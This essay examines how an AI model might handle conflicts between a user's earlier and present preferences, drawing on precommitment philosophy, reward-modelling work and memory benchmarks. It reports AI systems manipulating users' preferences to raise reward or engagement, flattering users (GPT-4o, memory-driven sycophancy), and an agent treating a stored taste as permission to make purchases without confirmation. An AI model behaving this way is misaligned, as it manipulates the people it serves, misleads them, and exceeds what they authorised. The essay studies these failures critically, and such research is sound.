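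## Deciding what to do when earlier and present preferences disagree

In January, a student tells an assistant "never write my essays for me", and the assistant saves the instruction. In June, the student asks it for a finished essay. OpenAI's Model Spec lets later instructions supersede earlier ones by default. This is usually sensible because people often change what they want and seldom announce it. But the default works badly if the student made the January rule to block requests like this one.

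### Four explanations for one request

The June request could be an exception for one night, a lapse the student will regret, a considered change of mind, or the result of something the assistant did. The student might type the same words in every case. Change-point detection could show that the student's behaviour has shifted, but not why.

An *exception* usually comes with a reason specific to that request, such as a shift at six or an essay for a compulsory history course. Students who say "I know what I told you, but..." still regard the rule as theirs. The assistant should write the essay and leave the rule in place, perhaps noting that it doesn't cover history. If the student starts asking for exceptions every week, the assistant should ask whether the rule still suits them.

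In a *lapse*, the student has no new reason to drop the rule. The student knew about deadlines and tiredness in January and made the rule anyway. The best evidence of a lapse is a record of similar nights that the student later regretted, or an advance warning from the student, such as "I'll ask you for one when I'm tired". On the night itself, the assistant can only predict regret. It should remind the student of the rule once and offer something that solves tonight's problem but departs less from the rule, such as an outline or a draft email asking for an extension. If the student still wants the essay, the right response depends on whether the rule was meant as a reminder or a lock.

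A *considered change of mind* still holds after a night's sleep. The student brings it up on Sunday morning, says the same on Wednesday, and may connect it to a change of plan, such as a job at home that doesn't require the certificate. The assistant should then retire the rule, keeping a dated record that it once applied. It shouldn't demand a good argument, because people can simply lose interest in a language, and whether the change lasts is better evidence than how well the student explains it.

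A *change the assistant caused* is the hardest to recognise because it can look like a considered one. Suppose that since March the assistant has offered finished paragraphs unasked and praised the student's efficiency. By June, the student sincerely believes that practice is a waste of time and can explain why, partly in the assistant's own phrases. Asking the student won't reveal the cause. Records of what the assistant suggested before the change would be better evidence, as would comparisons with similar students whose assistants behaved differently. The assistant should stop making the offers, tell the student about them, and ask again some weeks later. It shouldn't just reimpose the January rule, because people can endorse changes that someone else caused, as pupils often do with good teachers.

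### The argument from Ulysses

If the student meant the rule to limit their own later choices, it is a *precommitment*. In the classic example, from the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes.

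Pelc (2026) asks in *Ulysses Unbound* how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They have unusually good grounds for trusting the earlier one, because he gave the order to keep him tied up before the song could affect him, predicted that he would plead for release, and told them how to respond. The song makes him want to leave the ship but gives him no new reason to think it safe. Releasing him would probably kill him, while holding him would make him miserable for a short time, and the crew can untie him once the ship has passed.

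The student's rule has few of these features. It doesn't mention later pleas and has no end date. A missed evening of practice is easy to make up, and a tired student can still think about homework. So the Ulysses argument strongly supports some precommitments, but it doesn't show that an earlier instruction always outranks a later one.

It also matters who made the rule. Jon Elster had written about constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he reports that his friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, changed his mind by arguing that people in politics only ever try to bind others. Elster found this too stark but close to the truth, and noted that Ulysses also constrained his rowers by putting wax in their ears. If a parent typed "never write my essays for me" into the student's account, the rule may have some authority, but not as the student's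 precommitment.

### The contented patient and her earlier directive

Ulysses gets his old preferences back once the Sirens' song stops, but dementia can change a person's preferences permanently. Philosophers have used dementia to test how far an earlier decision can bind someone.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asks why others should respect choices that are bad for the person who makes them. He bases his answer on integrity, arguing that autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. He prefers this to the answer that people usually know their own interests best, which gives little support to instructions about dementia because the people who write them have never experienced it. Someone who cares about the shape of a whole life will also care about how it ends, so Dworkin argues for *precedent autonomy*, a right to have others follow decisions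 one made while competent, even if one's present desires contradict them.

Dworkin defends this with the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document saying he must not be given a blood transfusion, even if he later begs for one. After an accident, he does beg for one. If he is still competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give him the blood, because the plea is a new exercise of his autonomy. But if the accident has deranged him and he will be appalled by the transfusion when he recovers, Dworkin thinks giving him the blood would violate his autonomy.

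Dworkin holds that the deranged man's plea for blood doesn't cancel the document because the man has lost the general capacity to direct his life by his own values. Dworkin distinguishes losing that capacity from failing to use it in a moment of temptation. Predicted regret can't explain why he treats a competent man's plea differently, since he would give that man the blood even if the man were certain to be appalled tomorrow.

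In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin applies the argument to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order, and a medical student who met her described her as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now needs such treatment. He concludes that her right to autonomy supports following the directive. In his view, her critical interests, which concern what makes her life a good one, are still hers even though she no longer understands them. In the 1986 article, he had called such consequences "austere" and allowed that people might be unable to refuse a patient who pleads to live, but he held that giving in for any reason would override the patient's autonomy.

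The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future. In 1986, she also questioned whether someone whose psychology has changed drastically is still the same person. If not, the directive would be one person's instruction about another. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) adds evidence that people often overestimate how much illness and injury will reduce their well-being, and that many patients adapt to a life they would once have dreaded.

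*Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people often make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and that Margo may have cared more about her critical interests than about being happy. That is a fair answer if she knew she might be happy and refused treatment anyway. But people can usually revise ordinary decisions when they learn more, and Margo can't revise hers, so it is reasonable to ask for better evidence that she had considered that she might be content.

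The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's account of what Margo has lost. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, she explains that Dworkin's capacity for autonomy combines two abilities, having values and acting on them in a complicated world. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care about her family but be too confused to work out how to act on that. Jaworska thinks the patient's present values should then guide her care, with other people helping her to fulfil them. Seana Shiffrin requires even less, arguing that the ability to make choices and control one's experience by acting on them deserves protection.

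These writers disagree about Margo, but their arguments support the same conclusion about the student. The student can reason, has values and can act on them, so even Dworkin's argument gives the January rule no authority over a competent request in June, and regret on Friday wouldn't change that. Dworkin also requires an actual decision that anticipated the circumstances, so an assistant can't infer a precommitment from a few months of diligent practice.

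The student might still deliberately ask the assistant to refuse later requests. The comparison with the Jehovah's Witness is then less exact, because a doctor who withholds blood lets him die, while declining an essay forces nothing on the student. The assistant's position is similar to that of a friend who has promised not to hand over cigarettes. Keeping such a promise can respect a competent person, provided they can also cancel it.

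### Evidence that people want to bind themselves

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) studied people who had experienced their preferences changing and changing back. A *self-binding directive* tells clinicians to overrule a person's refusal of treatment during a future episode of severe illness. Of 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed a survey for the charity Bipolar UK, 719 (77%) thought such directives were a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against them.

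The researchers analysed written reasons from 565 of them. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 411 (89%) said illness distorted their thinking or decisions. They mostly described a definite shift, not a gradual decline, and many said their real views were the ones they held when well. Only 58 mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk.

Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 33 raised practical problems, such as a directive going out of date, and 26 said that their thinking could still be valid when they were unwell. One person described being happy and productive during mania and expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Another had a controlling family and found the thought of being committed forever daunting.

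These figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder in general. The response rate, including carers, was 5.61%, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. *Why have I not been told about this?*, which reports the wider survey, found that people tended to be more interested in self-binding if they had undergone compulsory treatment or if they trusted mental health services. Approving of the idea is also easier than signing a directive. In the same survey, 88% wanted to plan their care in advance, but 64% had not done so.

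The survey supports precommitment for people who know from experience that an episode will impair their judgement, but it gives much less support to an assistant that treats every late-night request as a symptom of illness.

Phones are a closer comparison. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen 60% could also use it to set daily limits for each app on their phone, with changes taking effect the next day. Some of these people were randomly assigned to a version that let them get extra time when they reached a limit, after a delay of up to 20 minutes, while others could get none. Anyone could opt out of the limits permanently, and about 4% did.

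Letting people set limits on their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers reduced that use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid people to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People without limits underestimated their future use by about 4%, even after a reminder of their past use.

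These results are stronger evidence than survey answers because they show what people do when they can bind themselves. But the participants had volunteered during the early months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues expect that just offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. Before the experiment, only 23% of people said they were moderately or very interested in limits, so an assistant shouldn't assume that everyone wants them.

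### Conditions for a fair precommitment

The phone app handled exceptions, lapses and changes of mind separately. People could get extra time for an exception, the next-day rule stopped them from raising a limit on impulse, and they could opt out permanently if they had changed their minds. An assistant could handle the student's rule similarly.

The rule's scope should be clear. "Never write my essays for me" might cover history essays, job applications or a single paragraph, and it doesn't settle whether the assistant should refuse if the student insists. The assistant should ask about both in January, before the answers become inconvenient. It should also check that the student, and not a parent or partner, wants the rule.

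The rule should have an expiry date, because people forget to update old instructions, as several respondents in the survey on bipolar disorder feared they would. The examination is a natural end point. A shorter trial makes sense if the student has never worked under such a rule, since people are bad at predicting what unfamiliar circumstances will be like.

It also needs a *way out*, preferably one that works after a delay. A tired student will often stop wanting the essay by morning, while someone who has really changed their mind will still want to drop the rule. Let p be the proportion of requests to suspend the rule that are lapses, s the proportion of lapses that a delay prevents, b the benefit of preventing one, and c the cost of delaying someone with a good reason. The delay is worth having if:

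p × s × b > (1 − p) × c

Suppose a delay prevents 80% of lapses, preventing a lapse benefits the student by 3 points, and delaying a justified request harms them by 4. The delay then helps on balance if more than about 63% of the requests are lapses. If the essay is due at midnight, delaying a request amounts to refusing it, and the harm might be 12 points. The delay would then help only if more than about 83% of the requests were lapses. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fair rule needs an immediate exception for emergencies and a long delay suits decisions that can wait.

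The student might therefore write: "Until my exam in September, don't write language essays for me, even if I ask. If I cancel this rule, keep following it until the next morning, unless it's an emergency." An assistant that declines an essay under this rule is following the student's own instructions, including the one about how to cancel the rule.

### Choosing for someone whose values will change

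A delay is little help when someone's values change over years. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age, he sincerely asks her to revoke it, and he may regard his change of mind as maturity. She has to weigh this request against her promise to the young man.

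The young nobleman tells his wife to regard the person who asks as a corrupted later self. But if earlier selves could always make that judgement, nobody could learn from experience. Parfit also describes wanting for years to be a poet, whether or not he went on wanting it. When he no longer wants to be one, it is hard to believe that he must write poems for his younger self's sake. The difference may be that the nobleman's promise concerns other people and a moral ideal, while the poems concern only Parfit's own life. The student's ambition is more like Parfit's.

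Sometimes a choice determines what a person will later prefer. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and will prefer being married if they stay single. They can't decide by following their future preference, because they will prefer the other life whichever they choose. Bykvist argues that how a person would feel about a life if they never led it is irrelevant to what is prudent, so this person can compare how they would feel about each life while living it. For example, an unhappy marriage might still be much better than a lonely single life.

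L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, can teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. People deciding whether to have such an experience can't choose by imagining how the outcome will feel, because they don't yet know what it is like or who they will be. Paul suggests that they may instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they will become. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* applies the idea to patients like Margo, arguing that preferences changed by such an experience are legitimate and deserve weight in the patients' care.

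In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats the choice as one that a person's past, present and future selves make together. The person gives a weight to each self's values and picks the option with the highest weighted total. *Ulysses' will* similarly proposes maximising expected utility across a person's selves at different times. Suppose the January student would gain 3 points if the assistant declined, tonight's student would lose 5, and Friday's student would gain 3. With equal weights, declining wins by 1 point. If tonight's student counts double, writing the essay wins by 4. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in choosing their weights. That is reasonable for someone deciding about their own life, but an assistant that chose the weights would be making much of the decision for them.

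### Preferences as something an AI can change

The philosophers mostly discuss changes that come from age, illness or a person's own choices. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that can change the people it is trying to satisfy. In their main example, Alice has health problems and asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

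Suppose a developer trained an assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than repeatedly encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

Carroll and colleagues replace the static reward function with a model called a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. It tracks the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function. An action can change both the outside world, s, and the person:

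(s, θ) → action → (new s, new θ)

This lets us describe what happens to Alice, but if her different states of mind favour different actions, the model needs an extra assumption about which state of mind should be used to judge the result.

Common training methods already rely on that assumption, often implicitly. Recommender systems that maximise total engagement count what people like at each moment, even after the system has changed their tastes. In one example, Bob strongly dislikes conspiracy theories, so first exposing him to them scores −100. The exposure also makes him like them, so each later one scores 100. The total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third, so maximising it rewards changing Bob's preferences.

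Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to counting the person's final view, because people compare answers after seeing them. This can reward whatever wins them over, including flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A developer could instead favour the person's initial view by learning their preferences once and training an assistant to satisfy them over long conversations. But if a user of a therapy chatbot begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns after the user would otherwise have started to question them.

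Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to Alice.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Likely result for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The assistant may soothe her worries so that she is easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | The same, with no weight for her earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | It refuses fast food even if she has good reason to change her mind |
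| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | It follows her as she would have become, but can't help her improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if the assistant leaves their development unchanged | It may be able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | Hers at the next step only | It orders the food if that pleases her now |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody treats as correct | It depends on who chooses the set |
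| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | It acts only if no possible Alice would lose |

Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it may still choose clickbait because it ignores the resulting loss of trust. A system that plans further ahead can account for that loss, but it can also earn more reward from other kinds of influence.

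ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if, by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach, it is expected to do at least as well as inaction:

expected value of policy, judged by θ ≥ expected value of inaction, judged by θ, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for any state of mind without making it worse for another. "Pareto" refers to this condition.

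Suppose the student could be either ambitious, as in January, or tired, as tonight. Compared with doing nothing, the ambitious student values a finished essay at −3 and an outline at 2. The tired student values the essay at 4 but the outline at −1, because it means more work. Each option is worse than nothing for one of them, so the assistant does nothing. If the tired student valued the outline at 1, the assistant could offer it. Each additional state of mind the student could reach could rule out more options, but doing nothing always passes because the test compares it with itself.

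Doing nothing also favours one of the student's preferences over the other. In January, the student asked the assistant not to write essays, so inaction satisfies that earlier preference. It also gives the earlier Alice what she wanted, because her fast food never arrives. A criterion meant to avoid taking sides therefore tends to favour whichever self wanted the assistant not to act.

Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly represent preferences about how one's preferences should change. This matters for the January rule, which is partly a wish about which of the student's later wants should count. They also show that two cases with the same mathematical structure can prompt opposite moral judgements. The model could assign identical numbers to an assistant that awakens a love of grammar and one that destroys it. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage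 to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

### Limits on conflict, regret and influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this model by limiting how an AI system may change people. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (including long-term commitments) and values. The student's wish for an essay tonight is a short-term want, and passing the exam is a practical goal. Being someone who does their own work is part of the student's identity, and caring about achievement is a value. Tastes have no layer of their own, so a liking for short answers would have to count as a want or a goal.

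The system tries to increase a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while staying within several limits. One is on *conflict between layers*. At each step, t, the system measures how far the layers disagree, and the total must stay below a tolerance, ε:

sum of (γ^t × disagreement at step t) ≤ ε

The number γ can make distant conflicts count for less. Kanwal and Tran suggest several measures of disagreement, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for complete disagreement. If the student's values give practice a probability of 90% and tonight's wants give the essay 90%, the divergence is about 0.53. If γ is 1, ten such nights add up to 5.3, which exceeds a tolerance of 3, so the assistant would have to reduce the conflict.

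It could make practice more enjoyable or suggest starting earlier in the day. But it could also reduce the conflict to zero by talking the student out of caring about the language, so that every layer favours the essay equally. Less conflict isn't always better for a person, since anyone who learns something difficult will sometimes want to stop.

Another limit applies to *later regret*, which is how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end of the period. This limit would count against an assistant that writes the student's essays and leaves them unable to pass an exam they still want to pass. It wouldn't count against the assistant that made Alice content with fast food, because she has no regrets at the end.

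Both limits therefore depend on a separate limit on *influence*. Kanwal and Tran compare the preferences a person would be expected to have with the system to those expected under some baseline, and limit both the total difference and the change at any one step. For an educational assistant, they suggest the baseline could be a human tutor. If the baseline were having no assistant, awakening an interest in grammar might count as excessive influence. They also require that the system not increase factual errors that affect preferences, such as a belief that reading finished essays is as good as writing them. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

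This describes the fourth explanation for the June request better than a single reward function could, but Kanwal and Tran present it as a sketch and leave most of the measurements open. Developers could make some of them by randomly assigning different versions of an assistant to many people, as Allcott and colleagues did with phone limits, and estimating how each version changes preferences on average. But for a single student, nobody can observe what June would have been like without the assistant. As Kanwal and Tran emphasise, asking about preferences can also change them, even in a careful survey.

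More data wouldn't settle how large a change is acceptable. An experiment might show that an assistant reduces interest in independent work by 5% over a year, but not whether 5% is too much. Kanwal and Tran propose stricter requirements for systems with more influence, which would put an assistant with years of memory under tighter limits than a tool someone uses once. Somebody still has to choose those limits, and a student who decides in January which requests the assistant should refuse has chosen one of them.

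## Testing an assistant that keeps the layers apart

Someone has to check that the assistant keeps to the limits a student or developer chooses. An assistant that confuses the layers can fail in several ways. These failures seldom show in a single answer, but they become clearer over weeks of use.

| Failure | What the student might notice |
|---|---|
| A passing request becomes a lasting trait | After one rushed evening, the assistant keeps offering finished essays |
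| A real change goes unnoticed | The assistant still plans around an exam the student has cancelled |
| A taste turns up where it doesn't belong | A condolence letter is three brisk sentences long because the student likes short replies |
| An inferred interest becomes a lecture | A request for a film to relax with brings advice to watch one in the language of the exam |
| Agreement grows as memory fills | The assistant used to dispute the student's claim that drills are useless, and now repeats it |

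Researchers have built benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, for most of these failures, nearly all of them in 2026.

### Remarks that turn into traits

*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,500 real conversations between people and AI systems, each 6 to 249 turns long. Human annotators checked which facts and preferences a system should remember from each one. In one task, a model receives existing memories and a new conversation, and must decide what to keep, add or modify. Its F1 score combines the share of its memories that are right with the share of the right memories it finds. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 0.78 out of 1, and GPT-4.1-mini scored lowest, with 0.62.

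Xiao and colleagues conclude that even strong models hit a ceiling. But two annotators working separately had an agreement score of only 0.84, so much of the remaining gap may come from cases where sensible people disagree about what to remember. The changes of preference were also less real than the original conversations, because GPT-5.2 wrote the new ones to fit a chosen action. This may have raised its own score.

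Memory systems that capture more of what matters also tend to store more that isn't worth keeping. EverMemOS captured 93% of the memories that annotators had approved, but these made up only 5% of what it stored. The benchmark also tests whether assistants keep fictional details out of later answers, for example when a middle-aged professional who once played a student in a story asks for help with a CV. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 84% of such cases and GPT-4.1-mini in 26%. All seven memory systems built on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than the plain model, at 14–22%.

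Often only the user knows whether a remark reflected a passing preference. In *CAPTURE* (2026), participants chatted with an assistant that did no personalisation. At the end of each session, they labelled every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. Researchers can use these labels to calculate how often a memory system updates its record when it shouldn't. The labels are better evidence than a benchmark writer's guess, but participants who call a preference "temporary" on the same day are partly predicting, and people are bad at predicting how stable their preferences are.

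An assistant can also mistake a stored taste for authorization. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with persistent memory, describes a preference for fast checkout that builds up over many exchanges until the assistant treats it as permission to buy things without confirmation.

### Changes that go unnoticed

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark built around ten invented professionals whose preferences, activities and goals change over time. Software simulated their conversations with an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter, with an average of 1,991 sessions per person in the longest version. Memora's questions test whether a system can recall facts, reason from them and make recommendations.

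Each question has a checklist of current information that the answer should include and outdated information that it should leave out. The score is:

score = max(0, included − λ × (1 − left out))

"Included" is the share of current items that appear in the answer, "left out" is the share of outdated items that don't, and λ is the share of the checklist that is outdated. Suppose a checklist has three current items and two outdated ones, so λ is 0.4. An answer with all three current items and one outdated item scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. An answer that lists all five items still scores 0.6. This penalty is mild, since someone who has given up meat would hardly consider a dinner plan with one steak dish 80% right.

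Even so, scores were low. On recommendations over a three-month period, GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 53 out of 100, and six memory systems scored between 34 and 46. No system scored above 11 on reasoning over the same period. The recall score of one memory system, A-Mem, fell from 72 to 41 as the period grew from a week to three months. Of 25 wrong recommendations the researchers examined from the best memory system, 16 came from outdated preferences. For example, the system offered a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

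The memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the results are weak evidence of how the same software would work with a current one. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model matters a lot. One of its tasks requires a system to identify the currently valid preference after an update. Storing both the old and the new preference is not enough if the model can't tell which one applies. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, A-Mem supplied both in 99% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 24% of those. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, overall accuracy on the task was 73% using A-Mem and 78% when the model was given the whole conversation.

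Some systems make this harder by retrieving the notes most similar to the question. When a user asks about dinner, an outdated note about food matches the question as closely as a current one. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one user whose dietary preferences gradually change, and finds that such a system has no way to rank outdated notes lower.

### Tastes in the wrong place

A benchmark can reward an assistant for following a preference without testing whether the assistant should follow it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark with 100 invented users who have 13 preferences each. Ten of these come up in conversation, as anything from a plain statement to hints scattered over several sessions. The other three follow from those ten. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products.

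Claude Sonnet 4 graded the open-ended answers of seven models, including GPT-5, from 1 to 5. Scores fell when users only hinted at their preferences, so that models had to infer them, and when the history grew longer. Among histories of the same length, scores were lower when unrelated chat separated the preference from the question. In moderately long histories, one sentence reminding GPT-5 to consider past preferences helped about as much as software that searched for relevant passages. Multiple-choice questions overstated the models' ability. If a user dislikes something, for instance, all three wrong options contain it, so the right one stands out.

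RealPref gives credit for awareness when an answer mentions the preference it uses. But *PersonaMem-v3* treats overly explicit statements like "I know you like X" as a form of over-personalisation. An assistant that opens with "Since you love jazz" could therefore score higher on RealPref but lower on PersonaMem-v3.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, test what they call rational personalisation, which includes knowing when to leave a preference out. For example, if someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep, the assistant should ignore that taste. Their benchmark, RPEval, has 953 checked cases in which a remembered preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. When the preference was irrelevant, people recognised this 86% of the time, GPT-5 12%, and DeepSeek-V3, the best of the four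 models, 38%. Both of these models were right 82% of the time when the preference should dominate. With several preferences to judge at once, people got every decision right in 73% of cases, and no model did so in more than 6%.

Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the evidence for this trend is weak. GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the lowest score, 6%.

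Their remedy is to consider how the user would have phrased the request if they had wanted the preference applied. A person who wanted something rhythmic would probably not have asked for help sleeping. This method got every decision right in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for the best alternative. It also resolved about 80% of a set of failures from a commercial assistant. On those failures, just reminding the model to judge relevance made things worse.

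Results from more recent models are no more encouraging. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) puts the same preference and request into two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where it shouldn't. A model succeeds only if it handles both, so it can't succeed by always following preferences or always ignoring them. The paper tests eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs.

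The models succeeded on 24–66% of pairs when they chose from four prepared replies, but on only 4–18% when they wrote their own answers. In 71–92% of pairs, their written answers used the preference in both situations. A model can recognise the right reply and still fail to write it, which is a good reason to distrust multiple-choice tests of personalisation.

One example shows how hard such answers are to grade. A user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee is at a market with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 picks the urn coffee from the list, but in its own answer it tells the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the answer doesn't choose something the user can afford. But a person who drinks only one kind of coffee might well prefer to wait. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that offered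 one option for each situation without committing to either, although a real user might find them useful.

Filtering memories before they reach the model can keep out helpful ones along with irrelevant ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often memories from one part of life intrude on another, such as memories of school appearing in a medical answer. It then tested a filter that admitted only memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, intrusions fell from 50% of cases to none, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

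### Reminders that become lectures

Existing benchmarks are weakest at measuring lecturing. *PersonaMem-v3* lists it as a form of over-personalisation, alongside mentioning someone's interests too often. The nearest direct measure is *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), whose 1,700 test cases cover irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26–61%. But *OP-Bench* measures repetition by how similar a model's answers to different questions are, so it can't distinguish a tenth unwanted reminder about the exam from ten short answers in the style the student likes.

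Testers have to ask the student whether a reminder was useful or came across as a lecture. They should also count the useful warnings that the assistant left out, as Cahyono did in his experiment with brevity. Otherwise, developers could stop the lecturing by making the assistant say nothing about anyone's interests.

### Agreement that grows with memory

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morality. A model then answers a related question, given either the whole conversation or only the notes that a commercial memory system saved from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no context.

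| What the model received | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Here, the assistant seems to flatter people more because it knows less about them. Mem0's notes on the moral questions averaged only 47 tokens, a few dozen words. Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to note-taking, which keeps the user's belief and drops the assistant's correction. With Mem0, whether the assistant had supported the user or pushed back made almost no difference. But when the user admitted the mistake, the rate of flattery on moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. Accurate beliefs in memory also corrected many answers the model would otherwise have got wrong.

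If the student once said that drills are useless and the assistant explained why they help, a note reading "thinks drills are useless" is accurate but risky. A better note would record the claim as the student's opinion and include the assistant's reply.

*PersistBench* reports much higher rates. Across 18 models, the median failure rate for sycophancy was 98%, and the lowest was GPT-5.2's 59%. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find cases that provoke failure, and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users meet the problem. Under the three-answer rule, a model that gives a bad answer 30% of the time would fail 66% of cases if its answers were independent.

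Evidence from real users is scarcer. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Adding a memory profile of the user produced the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from having any earlier conversation.

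General warnings can reduce errors from misused memory, but they can also weaken useful personalisation. Xiang and colleagues told models to use memory only when appropriate. With the whole conversation available, this instruction improved accuracy by 31.6% when memory conflicted with evidence, but it reduced performance by 13–21% on tasks where the model should have personalised its answer. Asking "Are you sure?" made most results worse.

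### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests use invented users, so the right answers have to come from another source, often another model. In *PairPref*, GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, and DeepSeek V4 Flash checked them and graded the models' written answers. Human reviewers agreed closely on a sample of revised pairs, but they were judging what an invented user should want.

A more serious gap is that neither RealPref nor Memora tests whether an assistant serves the user's durable interests. An assistant that wrote the student's essay every evening, in exactly the style the student likes, could do very well on RealPref. Memora does include long-term goals, such as keeping to a budget, but it scores whether the assistant can work out how much money is left, not whether anyone overspends less. Its longest simulation covers three months and involves no real people.

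Some studies, including the school experiment with AI tutors and the four-week trials of relationship-seeking models, measured what happened to people but didn't compare ways of learning what a person wants. The memory benchmarks don't isolate the effect of the learning method either, because the systems they compare differ in many respects at once.

### A trial of separate regimes

A fair trial would use one model and change only the learning regime. Suppose 2,000 adults who have booked a language exam six months away agree to take part. A computer randomly assigns 250 of them to each of eight versions of the assistant, which cover every combination of three settings.

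| Setting | Single | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Every click, rating, request and practice result feeds every estimate | Each layer's estimate draws mainly on the sources that suit it |
| Update speed | One speed, which a pilot study has tuned to work as well as possible | Slow for interests, faster for tastes, fastest for requests |
| Deference | The assistant does as the person asks | It follows tastes freely. If a request conflicts with an aim the person has stated, it mentions this once, offers an alternative, and complies if the person insists |

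If all three settings are "single", the layers learn from the same evidence at the same speed, so the assistant in effect has one estimate of what the person wants. If all three are "separate", each layer has its own learning regime. The six mixed versions test the evidence, speed and deference theses individually. For example, any benefit might come entirely from better evidence, in which case developers could leave deference alone. Every version can read the current message, so none would answer last month's request by mistake.

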